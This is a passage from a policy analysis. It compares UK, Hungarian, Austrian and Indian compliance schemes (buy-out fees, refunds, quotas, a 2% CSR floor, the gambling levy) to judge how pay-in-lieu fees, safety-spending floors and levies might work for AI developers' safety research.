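The share of the obligation that suppliers met by paying is therefore a poor measure of their willingness to comply. If AI developers paid instead of doing 30% of their required safety work, the legislature would need to know whether they preferred to pay or couldn't get more researchers and chips. A higher fee would increase compliance if they preferred to pay. If researchers and chips were scarce, it would mostly raise money, unless higher prices for them increased the supply.

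The scheme's effect on the amount of renewable electricity generated is harder to estimate. The number of certificates that suppliers presented grew more than fivefold between 2008–09 and 2024–25, but Ofgem does not estimate how many wind farms investors would have built without them. Part of the growth also comes from a change in how officials award certificates. Until 2009 each megawatt-hour earned one certificate. Since then some technologies have earned more and others less, so the 101.4 million certificates of 2024–25 represented only 74.8 million megawatt-hours. Offshore wind received about £138 of support per megawatt-hour, compared with £58 for electricity from sewage gas.

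A regulator could give extra credit for kinds of safety research that developers neglect, much as Austria counts a blind employee or a disabled apprentice as two workers. But extra credit lets a firm meet its total with less work. If neglected research counted double, a developer that owed 100 units could meet its duty with 50 units of it.

### Returning the money to firms that comply

Ofgem returns the buy-out money to suppliers instead of spending it on renewable power. It first deducts administration costs, which were about £10.5 million in 2024–25, and then divides the rest in proportion to the certificates each supplier presented. A certificate therefore saves its owner the buy-out price and earns a refund.

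Let b be the buy-out price, R the certificates that all suppliers owe and S the certificates they present. The fund collects b × (R − S) and divides it among S certificates, so each certificate is worth

b + b × (R − S) / S = b × R / S.

For 2024–25 this gives about £73. Ofgem's figure of £72.77 is slightly lower because of the administration costs and two suppliers that didn't pay.

The reward for complying rises automatically when certificates are scarce. In 2010–11, when 28% of the required certificates were missing, the refund raised each certificate's value by 39%. In 2015–16, almost none were missing and the refund was zero. If a legislature has set the fee too low, this rule partly corrects the error without a new law.

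The total cost to electricity customers hardly changes with the amount of renewable power generated. If certificates sell for their full value, suppliers' total cost is the buy-out price (the fee for each missing certificate) multiplied by the number of certificates required, regardless of how many are submitted. In 2024–25 that was about £7.7 billion. When wind farms produce less, the price of each certificate rises and customers pay the same total for less renewable electricity. Suppliers have historically passed these costs on through electricity bills, according to their trade association, Energy UK (2026). Since April 2026 the government has planned to pay up to 75% of households' share from general taxation instead.

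Refunds would work less well in AI, where a few developers would do most of the work themselves. An extra unit of work gives a developer a larger share of the refunds, but it also shrinks the pool of money that they come from. If f is the fee, the value to a developer of doing one more unit is

f × (R / S) × (1 − the developer's share of all the work done).

The table assumes that every developer owes 100 units, has done 60, and pays a fee of $6 million for each missing unit. Without refunds, doing one more unit would save a developer $6 million.

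| Number of identical developers | Value of one more unit with refunds |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0 |
| 2 | $5m |
| 5 | $8m |
| Very many | $10m |

A single developer would get all its money back and have no reason to do the work. With two developers, refunds slightly weaken the incentive the fee creates, and with five they strengthen it, but only while much of the work is missing. If all five had done 90 units, one more unit would be worth about $5.3 million to the developer that did it, less than the fee. Two developers could agree to do one unit each, pay $594 million each and get it all back. This is less of a problem among British suppliers because there were 87 of them in 2024–25, the largest had 18% of the obligation, and a supplier that buys one more certificate usually takes it from a rival rather than adding to the total.

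Refunds also leave no money to replace the missing work. If five developers each do 60 of their 100 units and pay $6 million for each of the other 40, the fund collects $1.2 billion. That could buy 150 units from outside researchers at $8 million each. To match that, refunds would have to lead each developer to do 30 more units.

### Suppliers that failed before paying

A payment in lieu is worth nothing if the firm goes bankrupt before paying it, as happened in the first year of the Renewables Obligation. Ofgem (2004) records that TXU, a large supplier, entered administration, a British insolvency procedure, in November 2002, and that the regulator served an enforcement order on it in September 2003. The rules at the time did not let a supplier pay after the deadline.

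The loss fell on firms that had complied and expected a refund from the fund. The fund now held less money, so certificates lost value. In Hansard (2003), Lord Jenkin of Roding asked what the government would do to restore confidence in certificates, since companies that wanted to build renewable power stations needed that confidence to raise money.

The scheme now has a rule called mutualisation. If failed suppliers leave a shortfall above a set threshold, the surviving suppliers have to cover it, up to a ceiling. For 2024–25 the threshold was £79 million in England and Wales and £7.9 million in Scotland. Ofgem reports that mutualisation raised about £120 million for 2021–22. Some suppliers that owed these extra payments had also stopped trading by the time the payments were due.

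The long delay before payment makes defaults more likely. A supplier that sold electricity in April 2024 could charge its customers for the obligation at once, but it did not have to pay until the end of August 2025, or the end of October with interest. Rebel Energy stopped trading on 1 April 2025, the day after the obligation year ended, and paid nothing. Tomato Energy paid about £2.1 million and stopped trading in November. Together they left about £23.6 million unpaid. This was too little to trigger mutualisation, so the other suppliers received smaller refunds.

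Annual payment would carry the same risk in AI. Some frontier developers make no profit and owe large sums under contracts they can't cancel. A developer could put off its safety work all year, planning to pay the fee instead, and then run out of money. Quarterly payments would limit the loss, as would a deposit refunded as the developer completed the work. Making rivals cover the shortfall would be harder in an industry with only a few firms, because each remaining firm would owe a large share.

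### How closely does AI safety work resemble these cases?

No government has tried letting AI developers pay instead of complying, so these schemes offer lessons for AI only by analogy. The table lists the features that matter most.

| Scheme | Fee compared with cost | What officials check | Result | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, from 2010 | 170% of the cheapest qualifying worker's cost | Disability certificates, staff numbers | 26% of required jobs filled | Tax revenue worth 0.24% of GDP |
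| Austria, around 2000 | About 8% of the median wage near the threshold | Medical register, monthly staff records | Four extra workers per 100 firms at the threshold | Subsidies for employing disabled people |
| UK, 2024–25 | £64.73, against £72.77 for a certificate | Electricity generated and sold, certificates | 89% of the obligation met with certificates | Refunds to suppliers that presented certificates |

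Safety research, like the employment quotas, depends on people who are hard to find. Hungary's fee looked more than high enough next to the minimum wage, but many firms seem to have faced costs beyond wages. Regulators who based an AI fee on researchers' salaries would also underestimate the cost of complying if they ignored recruitment, management time and the sales a developer loses when it moves chips to safety. Training more researchers may then increase safety research more than raising the fee would. Krekó and Telegdy similarly recommend that Hungary's government help more disabled people enter the labour market.

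Developers can move their own engineers into safety work, whereas Hungarian employers cannot increase the number of disabled people who want to work. The supply of safety research should therefore respond more to a fee than the supply of disabled workers did, although the new researchers may be less skilled at first.

Verification would be much harder in AI than in any of these schemes, because no outside expert certifies that a training run counts as safety work and no meter records it. In Austria a medical expert decides who counts as disabled, the employer has no direct say, and the welfare office checks the number of staff every month. A meter records how much electricity a wind farm produces. In 2024–25 Ofgem caught or prevented about £5.2 million of mistaken claims in a scheme worth £7.7 billion.

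Even in electricity, compliance is harder to check when it depends on where the power came from. Stations that burn wood must report on the origin and sustainability of their fuel. After an investigation in 2023, Drax, the largest British operator of such stations, agreed to an independent audit of data from its international supply chain. Compute poses the same problem, because counting chip-hours is much easier than establishing what they were used for.

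A certificate market also needs interchangeable units. A megawatt-hour from a Scottish wind farm can replace one from Wales, so it hardly matters which supplier buys the certificate. Public research tools are fairly close to interchangeable, so developers could trade credits for them, but monitoring a particular model is not.

An AI scheme would also be harder to evaluate. The Hungarian and Austrian studies compared thousands of firms on either side of a threshold, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Researchers would have to compare the same companies before and after the law, while the industry was changing quickly for other reasons. Accounts from before the mandate, which auditors would want anyway, would help researchers too. A legislature could also raise the fee in steps on dates set in advance, so that researchers could see whether developers' safety work changed each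 time. Some Hungarian firms began hiring a year early, which suggests tracking changes from the date of the announcement.

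## Do compulsory minimums reduce voluntary effort?

The disability quotas in Hungary and Austria led firms to employ more disabled people than they otherwise would have. But a compulsory minimum can also lead some firms to do less. A developer that already spends 6% of its compute on safety may treat a 5% floor as the official standard and cut back to it. Companies and philanthropists may also stop paying for safety research if a government funds similar work from a levy or in-lieu fees. A scheme with both a floor and a fund could reduce voluntary effort in both ways.

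### When public money replaces private money

Suppose two developers each give $300 million a year to shared safety research and care only about the total. The government then taxes each of them $100 million and spends the money on the same research. If each developer cuts its gift to $200 million, the total is still $600 million and each still pays $300 million. They chose this outcome before the tax, so they have no reason to choose a different one now.

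The same argument works for any contributor with wealth w that gives g and has w − g left. If it pays a tax of t and cuts its gift to g − t, it still has w − t − (g − t) = w − g left, and the government replaces the missing t.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) show in *On the private provision of public goods* that a small redistribution of wealth among contributors leaves the total unchanged, while a larger one can change it by changing who contributes. If the government taxed each of the two developers $400 million, for example, their gifts would fall to zero and the total would rise to $800 million. The total would also rise if the tax fell on a third developer that gave nothing, because it would have no gift to cut. A compute levy would charge developers that do little voluntary safety work as well as those that do a lot, so even under this theory it could raise the total.

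Full replacement also requires that contributors not care who pays. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, argues that people also give because of social pressure, guilt or the "warm glow" of giving. Only their own gifts satisfy these motives, so Andreoni concludes that public money replaces only part of private giving. Similarly, a developer that does safety research to improve its products, train its staff or impress its customers would lose those benefits if it left the work to a fund.

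Andreoni (1993) tested the theory in an experiment and found that the tax only partly replaced voluntary contributions. Subjects who paid the tax were also more cooperative than the others. But Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, a dollar of public money can replace less than a dollar of private money, exactly a dollar, or more.

### Churches and the New Deal

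Churches provided much of the help for poor Americans until the federal government expanded relief under the New Deal in the 1930s. In *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out during the Great Depression*, Gruber and Hungerman (2005) estimated how much church charity this relief replaced. They matched charitable spending by six large Christian denominations to local New Deal spending.

The Depression might have both increased relief spending and reduced church donations in the same towns, so simply comparing places with more and less relief could mislead. To address this, Gruber and Hungerman used political factors that influenced where relief money went. As a check, they also used institutional limits on what states could spend on relief. Both methods isolate differences in relief that should have had little to do with the churches.

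More government spending has led to less church charity. Gruber and Hungerman estimate that the New Deal reduced charitable spending by churches by 30%, accounting for nearly all of its decline between 1933 and 1939. Even so, each dollar of New Deal spending replaced only about three cents of church charity.

These figures imply that New Deal spending was about ten times as large as the church spending it could have replaced. Even if the churches had stopped all their charitable work, the loss would have been only about ten cents per dollar of relief. The small loss per dollar is therefore weak evidence about a fund closer in size to the private effort it might replace. If developers did $400 million of voluntary safety work and cut it by 30% in response to a $1 billion fund, the loss would be $120 million, or 12 cents per dollar in the fund.

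The rate of replacement also varies among donors. Hungerman later studied United Methodist churches between 1984 and 2000, when a court ordered an expansion of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. The churches responded by cutting their charitable spending, almost entirely in relatively homogeneous communities. An AI safety fund might similarly replace much of the giving by philanthropists, who want the research to happen, but much less of the work by developers, who also want to use the results.

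### India's 2% rule

India's Companies Act of 2013 provides evidence on how a minimum affects firms that already exceed it. Since April 2014, the Act has required larger companies to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on social purposes, such as education, health, poverty relief and the environment. The rule covers any company with a net profit above 50 million rupees (about $770,000 at the time), sales above 10 billion rupees or net worth above 5 billion rupees. Spending does not count if it is part of the company's normal business, benefits employees or political parties, or takes place outside India.

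The law was originally weaker than a spending mandate, because a company could spend less than 2% if its board explained why. A company that neither spent the 2% nor explained the shortfall faced a fine of 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each further day, or less than $6,000 a year. Each officer responsible faced the same fine.

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) uses accounts from nearly 4,000 firms to compare those the law covered with those it didn't between 2012 and 2015. The share of firms reporting any social spending rose by 33 percentage points more among covered firms than among uncovered ones, and average spending rose by about 6 million rupees more.

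These estimates may overstate the change. Most companies did not have to disclose their social spending until the law took effect, and Dharmapala and Khanna counted missing figures as zero. A company that had always given money but first reported it in 2015 would look like a new donor. But they also found that spending rose when they used only the years in which companies had reported a figure.

Share prices suggest that investors expected the compulsory 2% rule to cost companies money. When news of the rule first appeared, on 6 August 2010, companies just above the profit threshold lost 2.6% to 3.3% of their value relative to those just below it, though these estimates are imprecise. Prices should hardly have moved if investors had expected companies to comply by relabelling existing spending. Companies could offset some of the cost, however. The share of covered companies that advertised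 fell by about two percentage points relative to the others, which suggests that a few replaced advertising with social spending that also brought good publicity.

### Companies that already spent more than 2%

Disclosure was less of a problem for the 100 largest companies, because the securities regulator made them report their social spending a year before the law took effect. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 profitable companies in this group. The table compares the last fiscal year before the law with the first year under it.

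| Spending before the law | Companies | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total spending, 2014 | Total spending, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% of profit | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1bn rupees | 22.6bn rupees |
| 2% of profit or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4bn rupees | 13.0bn rupees |
| All | 55 | | | 30.6bn rupees | 35.6bn rupees |

The companies below 2% added 8.5 billion rupees, and the ten others cut 3.4 billion. The cuts offset 40% of the increase, so total spending rose by about 16%. The ten companies had such a large effect because they had provided more than half of the money before the law.

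Companies with unusually high spending in one year might have spent less in the next without any law. To check this, Dharmapala and Khanna looked at companies that had spent between 1% and 2% of profit, above the group's typical level of 1%. If spending had drifted back towards that level, these companies would have cut theirs. Instead, they increased it by about 0.4 percentage points.

This test is less conclusive for the ten companies above 2%. The law gave companies between 1% and 2% a reason to spend more, which could have hidden a natural decline among them. No large company was exempt, so there is no comparison group. The better evidence is that spending varied widely before the law and bunched at 2% afterwards, which a natural decline would not explain. The published version, *The impact of mandated corporate social responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018), reports the same pattern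 of increases below 2% and cuts above it.

In the simplest economic model, a company that already exceeds a minimum has no reason to change. But Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that the law may have made generosity less valuable as a signal. Suppose good companies spend 4% of profit to distinguish themselves from bad ones that spend nothing. Once the law makes the bad companies spend 2%, the good ones might have to spend 8% to stand out as clearly. They may decide that this is too expensive and spend only 2% too.

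The number in the law may also have become a target. In 1993 the US Congress limited the tax deduction for an executive's ordinary salary to $1 million. Dharmapala and Khanna note that some companies that had paid their chief executives less than $1 million then raised those salaries to that amount.

India's largest companies had to disclose their spending both before and after the law, yet those spending more than 2% cut back. Publishing each company's spending therefore doesn't reliably prevent such cuts, even though it lets customers see who exceeds the minimum. It may still help when only a few companies are under close scrutiny, as in frontier AI, but a legislature shouldn't rely on it alone.

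### Who complied?

Only about a third of 53 large companies with usable reports spent the full 2% in the first year. Nearly all the others gave an explanation, as the law allowed. Many said that the requirement was new or that they had struggled to find worthy causes in time, and several promised to make up the shortfall later. Dharmapala and Khanna found that most of the explanations lacked detail and were often unconvincing.

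The companies below 2% nearly doubled the average share of profit they spent, even though they could have explained instead. A public target can therefore change behaviour without a serious penalty. But an AI developer would have a much stronger reason to explain if doing so let it avoid a billion-dollar duty.

India later changed the law to require companies to transfer unspent money to designated funds. In effect, this replaced the explanation with a payment in lieu equal to the shortfall. The change should raise spending by companies that were spending less than 2%, because they must give up the money either way. But it gives a company spending 3% no new reason to keep doing so. Dharmapala and Khanna's data end in March 2015, before this change, so they don't cover companies' responses.

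### A 5% floor for two AI developers

Suppose two AI developers each have a $20 billion compute bill. One spends 6% of it, or $1.2 billion, on safety, and the other spends 1%, or $200 million, for a total of $1.4 billion. Under a 5% floor, the second developer has to add $800 million. Even if the first cuts its spending to the floor, a reduction of $200 million, the total rises to $2 billion.

The result can be different if the careful developer is much larger. The table shows three ways to divide $40 billion of compute between the two companies.

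| Compute bill, developer at 6% | Compute bill, developer at 1% | Safety work before the floor | If both move to 5% | If the careful developer stays at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $20bn | $1.40bn | $2.00bn | $2.20bn |
| $35bn | $5bn | $2.15bn | $2.00bn | $2.35bn |
| $5bn | $35bn | $0.65bn | $2.00bn | $2.05bn |

The careful developer cuts the share of its compute spent on safety by one percentage point and the other developer raises its share by four, so total safety work falls only if the careful developer has more than four times as much compute as the other.

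The two developers might not move all the way to 5%. On average, Indian companies spending above the 2% floor cut about 70% of their excess, while those below it closed about 60% of their gap. If the developers did the same, they would end up at about 5.3% and 3.3%. With equal compute, total safety spending would rise from $1.4 billion to about $1.7 billion. With the $35 billion and $5 billion compute bills, it would fall from $2.15 billion to about $2 billion. But India's law let companies explain a shortfall instead of spending the full amount, so an enforced floor should bring the developer at 1% closer to 5%.

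A fall in total spending would not always reduce safety. In Gan's model, raising a developer's safety share from 1% to 5% makes it learn about 38% faster, while cutting another's from 6% to 5% slows its learning by less than 5%. If safety work mainly protects a company's own models, the first developer's gain could outweigh the second's loss even if total spending falls. If the second developer publishes research that everyone uses, its cut matters more than the model suggests.

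How the law measures the floor also affects whether careful developers can cut back on safety. Anthropic estimates that it uses 6% of its research compute for safety. A developer with that share could still be below a floor of 5% of all compute and have to do more.

A legislature could avoid most of this displacement by setting the minimum above what any developer already does. But the right level for a careful company with many good projects may be too high for one just starting to hire safety researchers.

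### Crediting only new effort

A maintenance-of-effort rule compares each developer with its own past share instead of a common percentage. Under a mandate, the rule could require every developer to meet the 5% floor or its earlier share, whichever is higher. The careful developer would have to stay at 6% while the other rose to 5%, giving the totals in the last column of the table.

The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would attach a maintenance-of-effort condition to a subsidy. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a voluntary 25% tax credit for safety and security research by AI developers. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with any redactions that security requires, and maintain a public plan for managing risks as its models become more capable. The group recommends that the credit expire after ten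 years, so that Congress has to review it.

Eight kinds of research would qualify:

- AI security, including protection against attacks and unauthorized access
- alignment with human values
- transparency, including ways to interpret and explain what models do
- governance, such as oversight and risk management
- data privacy
- robustness and fail-safe mechanisms, which the proposal calls AI safety
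- fairness and the reduction of bias
- collaboration between people and AI

This list is much broader than research on catastrophic risk. Work on human-AI collaboration, for instance, could include a lot of ordinary product design, which makes it easier for companies to relabel that work as safety spending.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* leaves it unclear how much new research its proposed credit would buy. In its example, a fictional developer called Matrix has $40 million of qualifying research and receives $10 million, because the 25% rate applies to the full amount rather than to the increase over the previous year. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, it would receive $10 million for adding $1 million of research, compared with $250,000 if the credit covered only the increase.

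Haykel also describes the $10 million as income that Matrix would not have to pay tax on. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, this exemption would save the company only $2.1 million, while an ordinary credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million. Neither version would directly help frontier developers that lose money, so Haykel suggests the government could pay them the credit in cash or let them transfer it to another company.

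Crediting only the increase in safety spending is cheaper for taxpayers, but it rewards a developer for lowering its baseline first. Suppose a company normally spends $400 million a year on safety research and expects a 25% credit on any increase over the previous year. If it keeps spending $400 million, it gets no credit. If it spends $200 million this year and $600 million next year, it gets a credit on the $400 million increase, worth $100 million. It still spends $800 million over the two years, but $200 million of the research happens a year later.

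A baseline that moves every year also weakens the incentive for a developer steadily expanding its safety research. An extra $10 million this year earns a credit of $2.5 million. But it raises next year's baseline by $10 million, so the developer loses $2.5 million of next year's credit. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, its net gain is only about $230,000 in today's money, a subsidy of a little over 2%.

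Rapid growth creates the opposite problem, because a company can exceed last year's safety spending without making safety a higher priority. If a developer's compute bill grows from $20 billion to $80 billion in a year while its safety spending falls from 6% to 2% of that bill, its safety spending still rises from $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion. A baseline in dollars would reward this developer for the increase. In a fast-growing industry, a baseline set as a share of compute spending would usually be better.

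A mandate with a maintenance-of-effort rule gives developers a similar reason to cut early. If the law uses the year before it takes effect as the baseline, a developer with a $20 billion compute bill can lower its required share by cutting safety spending from 6% to 5% of that bill in the baseline year. It saves $200 million that year and at least as much every later year, as long as its compute bill doesn't shrink. Developers that had voluntarily spent the most could gain the most by cutting.

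The usual defence is to take the baseline from a period before companies expected the rule. In India, nearly four years passed between the first news of the 2% requirement and the date it took effect, so companies would have had plenty of time to reduce their spending before a baseline taken from the final year. Averaging over several years also helps, because a one-year cut from 6% to 5% lowers a three-year average only to about 5.7%.

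But an older baseline requires older records, which AI developers may not have. A government could require consistent accounts well before it proposes a mandate, although some developers would probably guess that one was coming.

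## Do compulsory contributions raise the expected money, and is it spent on its purpose?

A levy doesn't require a record of a firm's past safety work, because the firm owes the same amount regardless of how much it gave before. Its effect depends on how much money it raises and how that money is spent. Britain's levy on gambling companies, which replaced voluntary donations in April 2025 and pays for research, prevention and treatment, is a useful test. The government published a forecast beforehand, so the expected receipts can be compared with the actual ones.

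### The donations that came before

The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to charge a levy, but for almost twenty years no government used it. Instead, the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, required every licensed operator to donate something each year toward work on gambling harm, but had no power to set the amount. According to the UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy*, contributions varied widely. The Commission published the total but not what each operator gave.

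Donations still grew from about £10 million in 2019 to more than £53 million in 2022–23. Over £46 million of the 2022–23 total went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned treatment, research and publicity campaigns. In July 2019 five large operators had promised to raise their contributions from 0.1% to 1% of gross gambling yield, which is what a company keeps from bets after paying out winnings. The industry's trade association later offered to extend the 1% rate to all its online members.

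The UK government turned down the offer because it wanted independence as well as money. In its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), ministers said that many operators were not paying their fair share. They also cited a perception that the industry had too much influence over where the money went and how recipients used it. GambleAware used to give £1.2 million a year to specialist clinics run by the National Health Service (NHS), but NHS England had already stopped accepting the money in April 2022 because it came from voluntary industry donations.

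The evidence that the gambling industry influenced the groups it funded is mixed. GamCare, a charity that runs the national gambling helpline, relied heavily on industry donations. SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026) reports that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, found no evidence that the industry had influenced GamCare's services. An opinion piece, LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), argues that bookmakers used the groups they funded to promote "safer gambling", which put the focus on individual gamblers rather than on addictive products.

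Both could be right. An inspector who checks whether counsellors treat their clients properly would not notice that nobody had funded a study of how companies design online slot games. Similarly, an AI developer could donate to excellent research on how criminals misuse chatbots but fund no outside work on whether its own training methods make models deceptive. To find this kind of influence, an auditor would have to look at projects that nobody funded.

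### The forecast was too low

The levy is a percentage of an operator's gross gambling yield in the previous year. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, online operators pay 1.1%, casinos and betting shops 0.5%, and bingo halls and adult arcades 0.2%. The government wanted the rates to reflect how closely each kind of gambling is associated with harm and how high its fixed costs are.

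The original proposal exempted firms with a yield or gross profit of up to £500,000. The final version exempts only bills below £10, so a bingo hall with a yield of £6,000 has to pay £12. The National Lottery pays nothing, because it has its own legal framework and already contributes to similar causes.

| Estimate or result | Main online rate | Annual receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation in 2023, from industry data | 1% | £90m to £100m by 2027 |
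| Regulator's analysis of the same proposal | 1% | About £84m |
| Final decision in 2024 | 1.1% | £90m to £100m |
| First year, 2025–26 | 1.1% | Just under £120m |

The government raised the rates slightly because of the £84 million estimate. Receipts were then 20% to 33% above the new forecast, subject to final checks, according to a ministerial statement by Murray (2025).

The higher rates may have been unnecessary, because the original rates would probably have met the target. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025) shows that online licence holders paid about 83% of the money, or roughly £100 million. If nearly all of them paid the 1.1% rate, the original 1% would have raised about £90 million from online gambling. Casinos, betting shops and bingo halls would have added several million pounds.

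A forecast of receipts from an AI compute levy could miss by much more than this. If a legislature expected $1 billion from a 5% levy and developers' compute spending quadrupled, as Anthropic's recently did in a year, it would receive $4 billion. Charging the levy on the previous year's spending, as Britain does for gambling, would make receipts much easier to predict, because that spending would be known before the year began. But a developer whose compute bill had grown from $5 billion to $20 billion would then pay only $250 million, or 1.25% of its current spending.

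The gambling levy was also easier to collect than a compute levy would be. Every company that owes it needs a licence from the Gambling Commission, which collects the levy, so the Commission already had a list of payers and a strong means of enforcement. American AI developers need no licence to train a model. A tax authority could collect a compute levy, but it would first have to find out who owed it.

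### How much of the money was new?

The levy replaced operators' donations, which were £53 million in 2022–23, so only about £67 million a year of the £120 million is additional, before adjusting for inflation.

It looks even smaller next to what the industry had offered. If online operators paid £100 million at 1.1%, their combined yield was about £9 billion. The trade association's members made up about 90% of the industry, so a voluntary 1% from its online members might have raised around £80 million, perhaps £40 million less than the levy. The offer might have raised less than this, since members could have gone back on it and the government would have had no way to collect the money.

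The levy also displaced a less regular source of funding. An operator facing action by the Gambling Commission can sometimes pay money towards socially responsible purposes instead of a financial penalty. These payments follow enforcement action, whereas an in-lieu fee lets the payer skip a duty in advance. The consultation document reports more than £44 million of these payments since April 2023, including £32 million for GambleAware.

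In 2026 the Commission decided to send such payments to the government's general account instead. PressGiochi's *UK, Gambling Commission* (2026) explains that the Commission wanted to avoid duplicating what the levy pays for. The decision makes sense administratively, but work on gambling harm loses money it might have received on top of the levy. A government that introduced an AI safety levy could also redirect fines and settlements that had been paying for research.

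The levy raises far less than the harm costs. Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* cites a conservative estimate that harmful gambling costs the British economy about £1.4 billion a year. The levy's first-year receipts were less than 9% of that. The government had based its target mainly on the existing system's spending, and many consultation respondents asked for better evidence of how much the system needed.

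### From collection to the first grants

The government gives 50% of the levy to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. The consultation had suggested 40% to 60% for treatment, 15% to 30% for prevention and 10% to 20% for research, so prevention and research both received the largest shares proposed. Because the percentages are fixed, research stood to gain £4 million to £6 million when receipts exceeded the forecast by £20 million to £30 million, whether or not researchers had good uses for the money.

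Gambling operators became liable for the levy in April 2025 and had to pay by 1 October. Charities in England could not apply for prevention money until early 2026, and the first grants were due that April, a year after the levy began. Seven more organisations joined the prevention fund on 6 November 2026, bringing the total to 40 (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*).

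If the first grant took a year, which is not slow for a new public programme, two-thirds of the 18-month dangerous period in Gan's model would be over before any money was awarded. A compute levy introduced when the danger was visible could raise a great deal of money and still pay for almost no research in time.

The change was also hard on organisations that had relied on donations, even though the system as a whole had more money than ever. The government had told operators to keep giving until the levy began, and GambleAware used some settlement money for a fund to steady the system. SBC News reports that GamCare still built up a £16 million buffer to protect its frontline services during the transition. In Focus Gaming News' *Concerns raised over UK gambling levy rollout*, Mark Conway of the GLEN Network describes organisations that were preparing to cut jobs and had already written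 letters to staff they could no longer afford.

Independent AI safety groups would face the same problem if developers stopped donating on the day a levy took effect. If the groups had been receiving $100 million a year from developers and the first public grants arrived twelve months later, they would lose $100 million, and some of their researchers would probably take jobs at the developers. The government could avoid this by lending the fund money before the first levy receipts arrive.

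### Can outsiders follow the money?

A levy is difficult to trace from published figures alone. A fifth of £120 million is £24 million, but Innovate UK puts the research share for 2025–26 at £22.1 million. Administration costs or later corrections to the receipts might explain the difference.

Prevention spending is harder to trace. SBC News (2026) reports £25.4 million of grants to charities and other groups in England and describes this as about 30% of the levy, but 30% of £120 million is £36 million. The UK government's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* reports a separate £12 million for English councils in 2026–27. The two sums total £37.4 million, which is more than one year's prevention share, and Scotland and Wales are also entitled to part of that share. The grants to charities run from 2026 to 2028, so they probably draw on more than one year's receipts.

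A percentage in a press release is a poor substitute for accounts, though none of this suggests that anyone misused the money. The culture ministry has promised an annual report on the levy's finances and progress. In March 2026 a minister expected the first one that summer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026). The statute for an AI fund could require accounts that show how much the fund collected each year and how much of that it has promised to recipients, paid out and kept.

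Money can also stay unspent after a government has assigned it to a purpose, so an appropriation is weak evidence that anyone has received a service. American states set aside about $188 million for problem gambling services in the 2025 fiscal year and spent about $145 million, leaving about 23% unused (Tupikova, 2026, *US States Spent $145m of the $188m Set Aside for Problem Gambling*). Some of the unused money may have been for contracts that ran into the next year, so the figure doesn't measure waste.

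### Who controls the money?

Several public bodies now make the decisions that GambleAware used to make. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, controls most of the research money. In England, the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), which is part of the health ministry, handles prevention, and NHS England handles treatment. The Scottish and Welsh governments make their own decisions on prevention and treatment.

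| Body | What it decides | Source of its independence or dependence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GambleAware, before the levy | Treatment, research and campaigns | A charity that relied on operators' donations | Fast growth in funding, but NHS England refused its money |
| UKRI | Most research | Funds all subjects, takes no donations from operators for this work | 32 rapid evidence reviews, a research centre, 19 partnerships and four fellowships |
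| Gambling Commission | A small part of research | Gets over half its income from operators' fees | A £2.8m research budget for 2026–27 |
| OHID | Prevention in England | Part of a ministry | 40 organisations funded, complaints about refusals |
| NHS England | Treatment in England | A public health service | Complaints about opaque decisions during a restructuring |

The research council looks like the strongest of these models for an AI safety fund. Operators must pay the levy regardless of what UKRI's researchers find, so they can't punish an unwelcome result by withdrawing a donation. But UKRI has so far only started its gambling projects, so nobody can yet compare the quality of its research with what GambleAware commissioned, or say whether either reduced harm.

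The case for letting regulators fund research is stronger when the research is narrow and practical. The Gambling Commission knows which questions arise in regulation and uses its share to answer them. That share, £2.8 million, is about 5% of its total budget. An AI regulator could use a similar allowance to develop tests of unreleased models. But it might avoid research that could embarrass it, such as a study of dangers its own tests had missed, so there is reason to give most of the money to someone else.

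Moving decisions into government also doesn't make them transparent. LabourList complains that OHID turned down newer, independent charities over unspecified problems with eligibility or background checks, while older charities with healthy reserves got through. This is one side of the argument, and a funder has good reason to check that an organisation can handle public money. But a check on financial reserves will tend to favour groups that the industry has supported for years over those that refused its money on principle.

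AI safety groups without developer support could face the same disadvantage. Groups that had accepted donations and free computing from a developer would have more staff, better accounts and more finished projects. A fund could offset this by offering small starting grants and help with accounting, giving rejected applicants specific reasons, and letting them correct mistakes.

Another difficulty is that in small fields, the people who know enough to advise a fund are often the people it should pay. In January 2024 the British government asked Heather Wardle, a professor at the University of Glasgow, to lead a team that consulted experts on gambling prevention. She now leads the research centre that UKRI funds from the levy. There is no sign of anything improper in this, and excluding leading researchers from either role would have a real drawback. AI safety is also a small field, and many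 of its researchers have worked for developers or hope to. An AI fund would need to publish its advisers' interests and keep them out of decisions on their own applications and those of recent employers.

The choice of ministry matters too. The culture ministry oversees the gambling levy and is also responsible for the gambling industry. LabourList claims that the ministry opposed increases in gambling taxes and cared more about operators' welfare than their customers'. The claim is partisan, but the ministry's duties would conflict even if it had behaved well. It would be unwise to let a department responsible for making its country a leader in AI choose which risks the fund should study.

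### Protecting the purpose in law

Earmarking can protect a levy's general purpose without protecting the part its supporters care about most. The Gambling Act limits the money to projects connected with gambling addiction, other harm or exploitation associated with gambling, or the aims of gambling regulation. But the 50%, 30% and 20% shares are government policy and aren't in the regulations that introduced the levy, so ministers could move money from research to treatment without changing the law.

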